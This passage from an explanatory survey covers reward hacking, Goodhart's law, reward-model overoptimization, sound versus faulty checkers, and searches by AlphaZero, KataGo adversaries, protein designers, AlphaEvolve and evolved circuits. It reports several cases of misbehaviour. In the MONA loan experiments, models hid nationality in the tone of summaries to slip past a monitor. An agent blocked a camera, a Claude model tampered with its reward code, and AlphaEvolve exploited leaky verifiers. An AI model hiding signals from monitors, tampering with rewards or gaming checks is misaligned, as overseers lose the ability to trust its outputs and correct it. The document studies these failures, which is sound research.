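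In the second setting, the model summarized each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and its scores dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without nationality, and the swap didn't affect its scores. MONA's advantage didn't depend much on the monitor. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, ordinary training still produced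 hidden signals.

The third setting was a grid in which a camera ended the task after an agent pushed one box into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and pushed both boxes in, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA fails if the approval depends on real outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish each case. The model being trained learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Because approval is a reward, a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer.

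MONA also reduces performance somewhat. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They also point out that the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Formal proof is similar, so for a prover that can only submit proof steps to a sealed checker, MONA would discourage surprising proofs while preventing little harm. MONA is more useful when an agent can influence how people or programs evaluate it.

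### Whether reward becomes the target

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it seek rewards, though much of the argument about verdict targets assumes it does. In the training methods he considered, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting trash in a can strengthens the computations that recognize and pick up trash. If the robot later learns that a button controls its reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because its training hasn't reinforced doing so. Turner also pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making it their goal.

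*Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the states an agent acts to reach from the measure of success that shapes the agent. If training stops before deployment, the two can diverge, because the agent keeps acting on what it has learned after the measure has stopped changing it. An agent that continues to learn acts to reach those states while the measure is still changing it.

The essayist Gwern replied that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of methods and that reward is the target for many others. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes the dispute. Gwern's examples include AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that looks ahead through possible moves and favors those that lead to predicted wins. In such a system, the reward is part of what the search maximizes.

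Russell's AlphaGo and the agents in the tampering diagrams pursue reward by assumption. Turner objects that ordinary training may not produce agents like them, so both points can be right. That objection doesn't show that training would produce a safer target instead. As long as a prover can only search for proofs, it earns the same reward whether its target is the formal property, the checker's verdict or an outcome, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. The loan experiment also doesn't settle which target training produces, because a model can learn a trick that raises its reward without having reward as its goal.

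Turner now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models read about rewards, and about AIs that seek them, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward that already exists. Still, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model toward tampering with its own reward code, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably prefers a higher reward to a finished task.

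## What an exact check does to over-optimization

A system that never tampers with its reward can still go wrong by optimizing an imperfect measure too strongly. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) gave it its usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a university department that judges its research by its number of publications. When the department tries to maximize that number, it publishes many variations of the same paper, so the number rises while the research gets worse.

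### True value plus error

A simple model of Goodhart's law treats a candidate's score as the sum of two parts:

score = true value + error

The optimizer sees only the score. Suppose that true value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a candidate's expected true value is then a fixed fraction of its score:

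expected true value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. If the two variances are equal, a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one with a score of 7 has an expected true value of 3.5. The gap between score and expected true value grows as the score rises, but a higher-scoring candidate is still better on average.

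This can change if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. In the table, true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error follows the same distribution in one case, and in the other it exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. The last two columns give the average true value of the candidates kept.

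| Candidates kept, by score | Bits of selection | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 1 in 1 million | 20 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a score above 10 could come from a true value above 10, with probability about 1 in 10²³, or from an error above 10, with probability 1 in 1,000. Almost every candidate with such a score therefore has a huge error and an ordinary true value. More generally, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of unselected candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit as the threshold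 rises.

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as the error's tails. In a counterexample from the same paper, only candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error, and that error is normally distributed. The highest scores then go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, and the average true value again returns to 0.

### Experiments with reward models

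Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and then optimize the chatbot for the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues studied how far this optimization can go before the answers get worse. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

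They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's typical answers, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or almost 16 bits of selection. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons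 did little better than chance.

Normally distributed, independent errors can't explain the fall, because under them the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy will favor length even where extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, found mostly light-tailed scores, and suspect that the proxy's errors depend on an answer's true value. Answers that fool a proxy may have features that people dislike.

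Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved the model much farther from its original behavior than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A divergence limit that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another. Their gold model only stands in for human judgment, so the experiments leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want.

Later work has connected the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

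√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization can't produce more real improvement and may do harm. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how the gain depends on M, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line explained 57%. In the theory, squaring the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

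### What the proxy leaves out

Another standard model, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), has no error term. People value several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Maximizing the proxy drives every other feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on those features could have raised the proxy instead. To show that this eventually harms people, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness. Roughly, it requires that continuing to change the world in any one direction must eventually either exceed the resource limit or push true value below any chosen level.

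Neth argues that this condition misdescribes the failure. In one example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, and neither feature can go below 0. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximizing it leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This leaves people worse off if they started with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but better off if they started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to explain when the proxy does harm. It is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of true value that has a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

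Neth's Actual Balance condition holds if some feature that the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. It holds for the start with 3 units of each but not for the start with 2. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible worlds keep some omitted feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximizing the proxy misses the best result but may still leave people better off than they were.

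These results describe where optimization eventually leads but don't predict when true value will start to fall. Neth suggests stopping when things get worse, but acknowledges that people may not notice in time. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how strongly developers optimize it, because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They consider severe failure the plausible default, but this is a judgment about which errors are typical, and the theorems of Kwa and colleagues allow either result.

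### A sound checker

A checker is sound if it never accepts an artifact that lacks the property it tests for. A longer search therefore can't make the accepted artifacts less likely to have that property. If 1 text in a billion is a valid proof, a program may have to try billions of texts to find one, but the proof it finds is as valid as one found on the first try, because the checker rejects every invalid proof.

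Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call an exact check an oracle verifier and give proof checkers as an example. If the checker wrongly rejects some valid proofs but not all of them, the program can keep trying for one that passes. Maier and colleagues argue that no trained model satisfies its objective exactly. However, a prover's mistakes only lead to more rejected texts.

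A pass-or-fail check also limits how much there is to gain. All valid proofs get the same score, so if 1 text in a billion is valid, finding one takes about 30 bits of optimization, and further searching can't improve the score. A numerical score usually has no such limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about neglected features assumes that more of whatever the proxy counts always raises the proxy, but a text that has already passed can't score any higher. The limit applies only to a program that ranks texts, because an agent that ranks actions can keep raising its chance of passing.

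Developers can also add a second measure, such as the step penalty that trains AlphaProof to find short proofs. Strong pressure toward brevity may make proofs unreadable, but it can't make them invalid as long as Lean checks each one.

### A checker that errs once in a million

Real checkers can have bugs, and test suites don't cover every case. Suppose that genuine solutions make up a share p of all candidates, and false accepts make up a share e. If the checker accepts every genuine solution, then:

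genuine share of accepted candidates = p ÷ (p + e)

Suppose the checker accepts one in a million false candidates (e). Among a billion candidates, it then accepts about 1,000 false ones. If one candidate in a thousand is genuine (p), it also accepts a million genuine solutions, so 99.9% of what it accepts is genuine. If one in a billion is genuine, it accepts about one genuine solution, which is only 0.1% of what it accepts.

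| Genuine share of candidates | Bits needed to find one | Genuine share of accepted candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 30 | 0.1% |

This checker is reliable for searches up to about 20 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1/e. At 20 bits, an accepted candidate is as likely to be false as genuine, and each further bit of difficulty halves the ratio of genuine solutions to false ones. For 99% of accepted candidates to be genuine, the search has to stay below about 13 bits. So the amount of optimization matters again, even though the program searches only through artifacts. But the harm here is a wrong answer that people believe, and such errors give the program no reason to acquire resources or resist being switched off.

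The length of the search matters too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the probability that a program which tries N candidates, and picks at random from those accepted, ends up with a genuine solution:

p ÷ (p + e) × (1 − (1 − p − e)ᴺ)

The first part is the limit that no amount of searching can exceed, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts anything. In the case where 1 candidate in a billion is genuine, the program almost certainly has no accepted candidate after 1,000 tries. After a million, it has one about 63% of the time, and that candidate is almost always false. A short search can therefore miss the checker's flaws.

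When a false answer is worse than no answer, it may be best to stop trying early. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on programming problems, with a reward for each correct program and a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computing was free, and for some weak models and high penalties it was zero. Problems that remain unsolved after many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

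### What the calculation assumes

The example treats p and e as known, but nobody knows what share of candidates would solve an unsolved problem. Estimating e takes many tests. Even if a checker rejects all of 3 million wrong candidates, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about one in a million. Both p and e can also vary from problem to problem. Iyengar cites a language model that solves problems in a mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

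Requiring approval from a second checker can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two such checkers, each wrong once in a million, would reduce e to one in a trillion and extend the reliable range from 20 bits to 40. If both accept the same wrong answers, the range stays at 20. Shared errors are common among language models acting as judges. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among more judges can even lower the genuine share if it increases false accepts by a larger factor than correct ones.

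The most important assumption is that the candidates come from a fixed distribution. A program that builds new candidates from earlier accepted ones breaks this assumption, and so does training. If one in a million of a model's programs passes by exploiting a gap in the tests, and training rewards that trick whenever it appears, the model may learn to use it on purpose. Once half its programs use the trick, e has risen from one in a million to one in two, and the reliable range of the same checker has shrunk from 20 bits to 1. Training can also make genuine solutions more common, so the result depends on which the model learns faster. The trick has the advantage on very hard problems. When p is one in a billion and e is one in a million, 99.9% of the rewarded outputs are false.

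With a sound checker, e is zero for every distribution of candidates. Training can make valid proofs more or less common, but there are no false accepts to reward.

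## Game-playing, protein-design and algorithm-discovery systems

Few working systems have a sound checker for everything they do. The rules of a board game determine the winner exactly, but a program has to estimate which moves are good. Protein designers rely on a model's predictions until a laboratory tests the result, and some engineers have scored candidates using measurements from an electrical instrument. All of these searches have produced remarkable results, and most had no effect outside their task.

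### How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It had the rules of each game but no records of human play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

The program combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and gives each move a probability, which is a guess at whether the move is worth exploring. It also estimates the final result as a value from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

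Before each move in training, the search runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. At each branch, the standard version of this search follows the move with the highest total of:

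average value + c × move probability × √(simulations so far) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its total is about 0.20. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 10 visits and an average value of 0.30, so its total is about 0.39. The next simulation tries B because its total is higher, even though the network gave it a lower probability than A.

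After 800 simulations, the program picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits. When the game ends, training moves the network's values toward the actual result and its probabilities toward the shares of visits. If B received 500 of the 800 visits, training would push its probability from 0.1 toward 0.625. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better targets for the next round of training.

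AlphaZero trained for 9 hours on 44 million games of chess and for 34 hours on 21 million games of Go, with 5,000 specialized chips generating the games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, because AlphaZero's network concentrated the search on promising moves.

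AlphaZero chooses every move from a fixed list. The list for Go has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing, and the list for chess has 4,672. The software sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. Choosing one entry from the Go list takes at most 8.5 bits, so 100 moves take at most 850 bits. Those bits can only determine where AlphaZero places stones and when it passes, because the list contains no other actions.

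AlphaZero's knowledge is just as narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on shogi can't play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Engineers also chose the hardware and the length of training, so the program had no way to obtain more of either.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and even 21 million training games cover only a few billion of them. A program has to rely on what its network has generalized from training to handle the others.

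Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions where those estimates go badly wrong. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started from random play, trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo, and used KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

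The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

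They repeated the attack against the protected version, and the new adversary found a different weakness: it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, KataGo plays far better than any human, but the adversary still won 95.7% of games. It also won 72% of 50 games against an unprotected KataGo with 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

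KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. More search improved these estimates but did not remove the error. The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win.

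The adversary exploited KataGo's learned estimate of who was winning, which stands in for the result under the rules. The rules of Go contain no error to exploit. This is the same kind of failure as over-optimizing a proxy (Goodhart's law), except that an opponent does the optimizing. Exact scoring of finished games made KataGo superhuman on average, but its judgment was still inexact in positions it rarely saw.

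KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested longer versions of this defense and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defense | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
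|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, version of December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same method with more positions, version of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | Long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

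In each round of the nine-round defense, a new adversary learned to beat KataGo, and KataGo then trained against it. KataGo learned to beat every attack it had met, but variations that look trivial to a human still defeated it. The attack that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program has little incentive to explore strange positions when its opponent plays the same way.

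The defenses failed, and the result was lost games. Even when KataGo was completely wrong about who was winning, it could only place another stone or pass.

### Designing proteins against a predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10¹³⁰. Specifying one takes about 432 bits. Finding a useful protein takes fewer bits, because many sequences fold into nearly the same shape.

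Protein designers often want a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. No existing program can determine exactly whether a sequence will bind, so somebody has to make the protein and test it in a laboratory, which is slow compared with a computer search.

Earlier methods mostly used Rosetta, a software package that estimates the energy of a folded protein. Designers generated thousands of small protein shapes, fitted them against the target, chose amino acids with favorable energies and kept the best-scoring designs. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, a study of newly designed binders for the virus that causes COVID-19, success rates for these methods were generally below 1% or below 0.01%, depending on the target. The study attributes the low rates to inaccurate energy estimates, a search that covered too few of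 the shapes a protein can take, and weak filters. *Identifying well-folded de novo proteins* reports that many designed proteins grown in bacteria failed to dissolve, clumped together or never settled into a definite shape.

Structure predictors improved the filters used to choose which protein designs to test in the laboratory. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, also gives a confidence score for each part of its prediction. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* used such predictors to screen Rosetta designs for sequences predicted to fold and bind as intended, which raised the laboratory success rate nearly tenfold.

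A more aggressive method, which designers call hallucination, optimizes the predictor's confidence directly. The program starts with a random sequence and represents each position by 20 adjustable numbers, one for each amino acid. AlphaFold2 predicts how the chain will fold and fit against the target. The program then calculates how a small change in each number would affect AlphaFold2's confidence and adjusts all the numbers to raise it. After many repetitions, it settles on one amino acid at each position.

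This strongly favors sequences that exploit any errors in AlphaFold2, which learned from proteins whose structures scientists had managed to determine. That data contains few examples of proteins that clump or never fold, so AlphaFold2's high confidence in a shape does not guarantee that the protein will behave well in a cell. *Robust deep learning-based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas et al., 2022) reports that most of the proteins the team made from earlier researchers' hallucinated designs were insoluble. The team then used ProteinMPNN, a neural network that proposes sequences for a given shape, to write new sequences for the same kinds of shapes, and 73 of the 96 redesigned proteins were soluble.

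BindCraft (2025) combines hallucination with this repair. As *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes it, the workflow has three steps:

1. It optimizes a binder against a version of AlphaFold2 trained on groups of proteins, rewarding confidence and contact with the target.
2. It uses a version of ProteinMPNN to rewrite the parts of the binder that don't touch the target, which makes the protein easier to produce and dissolve.
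3. It filters the designs with another version of AlphaFold2, which has never seen groups of proteins during training, and with tests of physical energy and contact.

BindCraft's developers report that between 10% and 100% of designs worked, depending on the target, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. A rise from 0.01% to 10% would be a 1,000-fold increase, meaning that the computer now does about 10 bits of selection that the laboratory used to do. The comparison is rough because the studies used different targets and standards of success. Even at a 10% success rate, nine of every ten designs the computer accepts fail.

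The filter in the third step helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the model being optimized. Both are versions of AlphaFold2, so they probably share some errors. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which introduces a newer program, Genie 3, compares hallucination with models that learn to generate binders directly. Hallucination has so far performed better but takes more computation. The paper mentions one proposed explanation, that hallucination optimizes the same predictor that later evaluates the designs, so its designs are bound to score well. If so, a high pass rate could partly result from using the same predictor for both steps.

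For that reason, the success rates in design papers need careful reading. *AlphaDesign*, another system built on AlphaFold, counted 39.1% of its 50-amino-acid binders as successful because the predicted structure stayed within 2 ångströms (about the width of an atom) of the intended one and the predictor was reasonably confident. With a limit of 1 ångström and a stricter confidence test, the figure fell to 6%. Both figures measure agreement with a predictor, not the share that would bind in a laboratory.

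In protein design, the search can change only a string of letters. People decide which strings to make into physical proteins, and they run the tests. When the search exploits errors in the predictor, the result is a protein that doesn't work.

### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a basic operation in computing. The ordinary method for two 2×2 matrices uses 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses 7 multiplications but more additions. Larger matrices can be treated as 2×2 grids of blocks, so applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

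*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for these algorithms as a game. Its system, AlphaTensor, is based on AlphaZero. A three-dimensional table of numbers represents the multiplication problem, and each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication. When every number in the table reaches zero, the list of moves is a correct algorithm, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications it needs. For 4×4 matrices, a move consists of 48 numbers, each between −2 and 2. Specifying one of the 5⁴⁸ possible moves takes up to 111 bits, compared with 8.5 bits for a move in Go.

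AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is useful in some computer applications. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix in ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the best known number of multiplications from 80 to 76. A program can check any such result exactly with integer arithmetic. For the 4×4 case, it adds up the moves and compares the total with the 4,096 numbers in the starting table, so a false algorithm can't pass, however long the search.

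AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to code for computing on encrypted data, describes the process. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from its database, has a large language model modify them, then compiles and scores the new versions. It keeps correct programs with high scores, while preserving enough variety to avoid getting stuck, and repeats the process.

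AlphaEvolve matched the best known matrix multiplication result for 38 of 54 sizes and improved it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Its most famous result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. Applied recursively to blocks, it needs roughly n^2.79 multiplications for n×n matrices, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's.

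A later project used AlphaEvolve to study ω, the smallest exponent for which two large n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω arithmetic operations. The exact value of ω is unknown, but it is at least 2, because the product has n² entries. A 2024 proof showed that it is at most about 2.3713, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered this upper bound. AlphaEvolve repeatedly modified an optimization program that ran for about five hours on one graphics processor and returned an upper bound on ω.

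Because that program rounds its numbers, the researchers converted the best solution into exact fractions and recalculated everything. They also replaced each logarithm with a fraction that erred in the safe direction. For instance, if the argument needs ln 2 to be at least a certain size, 0.693 is safe because the true value is slightly larger. The search could use fast approximate scoring because the published claim rests on this exact check.

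Other groups have built similar systems. OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two more from March 2026, CodeEvolve and EvoX. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern. For example, a 3×3 grid can hold at most 6 ones if no two rows and two columns may have ones at all four crossings. A program can check such a grid exactly by counting the ones and examining each pair of rows with each pair of columns.

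### Searches that found weak verifiers

The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano worked with two Google DeepMind researchers to test AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answers to most of the problems and improved several. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres, one more than the previous record, so that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

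In search mode, AlphaEvolve uses a small number of language-model calls to direct a large amount of search. One example task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four lines. There are 1,225 possible lines, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible drawings. AlphaEvolve writes a program rather than a drawing, and the program gets a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best drawing found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials.

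Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they called a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. One flaw was a verifier that checked a condition only at selected points when it should have checked every point. Another was a setup that used unreliable answers from a cheap language model.

In their first problem, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a function with a high score. Calculating the score required integrals, which measure the area under a curve, and the scoring program estimated them numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up proposing a wildly irregular one that exploited the estimates to get an impossibly high score.

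For example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at 10 evenly spaced points. A curve with a height of 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else will get an estimated area of 1, although its true area is 0. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded functions made of steps of fixed width. A program can calculate the relevant areas exactly for such functions, so there would be no estimation errors to exploit.

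On several other problems, the researchers made the final check stricter than the one used during the search. For one problem in analysis, they compared a fast verifier that rounds its numbers, which they call leaky, with a slower one that uses exact fractions. For the touching spheres, the search minimized the total overlap between spheres. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. Some other answers, including certain arrangements of points on a sphere, remain high-precision candidates because nobody has yet turned them into exact ones.

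A surprising score can come from a mistake in the researchers' analysis rather than a faulty verifier. On a problem about polynomials, researchers thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfied an inequality, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that slightly more pairs did. The researchers then found that they had overlooked a condition that the roots must add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities based on AlphaEvolve's numbers, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved them.

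Designing a good score takes a lot of human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of specialists working with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues found that subject experts always got much better results than other users. For one problem, telling AlphaEvolve that a better construction existed was enough for it to find one.

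In the reported cases, AlphaEvolve cheated by submitting mathematical objects that a flawed score overrated. It was still less restricted than AlphaZero, because it writes ordinary program code, which can in general open files or connect to other computers. The form of the artifact does not prevent this, so confinement depends on the computer that runs the evaluator.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

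Two older experiments had far less computing power, but their searches did exploit the physical world. Both used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests a population of designs, keeps and combines the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. Both scored the designs by measuring real hardware.

Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit used 100 logic cells of a reconfigurable chip, configured by 1,800 bits. The algorithm loaded each design into the chip, played both tones and measured how differently the output behaved. It ran a population of 50 designs for about 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 tests.

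The final circuit worked almost perfectly, although it had no clock, which engineers normally use to keep such circuits in step. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed those cells at a constant value. They presumably influenced their neighbors through physical effects such as electrical interference or the shared power supply. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to a different part of the same chip. The evolved circuit relied on properties of that piece of silicon that circuit diagrams don't include.

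In *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. Their algorithm controlled about 1,500 switches that connected transistors on a board. Some high-scoring circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating a signal, using the board's own wiring as an antenna. These circuits were false accepts because the measuring equipment registered a signal like the one the researchers wanted.

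Neither algorithm had any information about radio waves or computers, and neither could plan. Each could only change settings and receive scores. But each trial took place in a laboratory, so anything in the room that affected the measurement could also affect which circuits survived. Because circuits were selected by their scores, one could survive by using its surroundings to get a good score.

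The radio would not have evolved in a simulator, because the simulator would have contained no nearby computers. A simulator would also have left out the effects that made such a small circuit possible in Thompson's experiment. The circuits acted outside their task only in a limited sense, since they used signals that were already present and did not change the computers or acquire anything. Still, they show that a search can exploit its environment without having any model of it.

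### What this says about more general systems

The table compares the systems by how large a space they search and by whether they used anything outside the task.

| System | What it varies | What scores it | Size of the space | Anything used outside the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero playing Go | One of 362 moves at a time | The rules, when the game ends | About 571 bits of positions | No |
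| Protein design program | Amino acids | A predictor's confidence, then a laboratory test | 432 bits for a chain of 100 | No |
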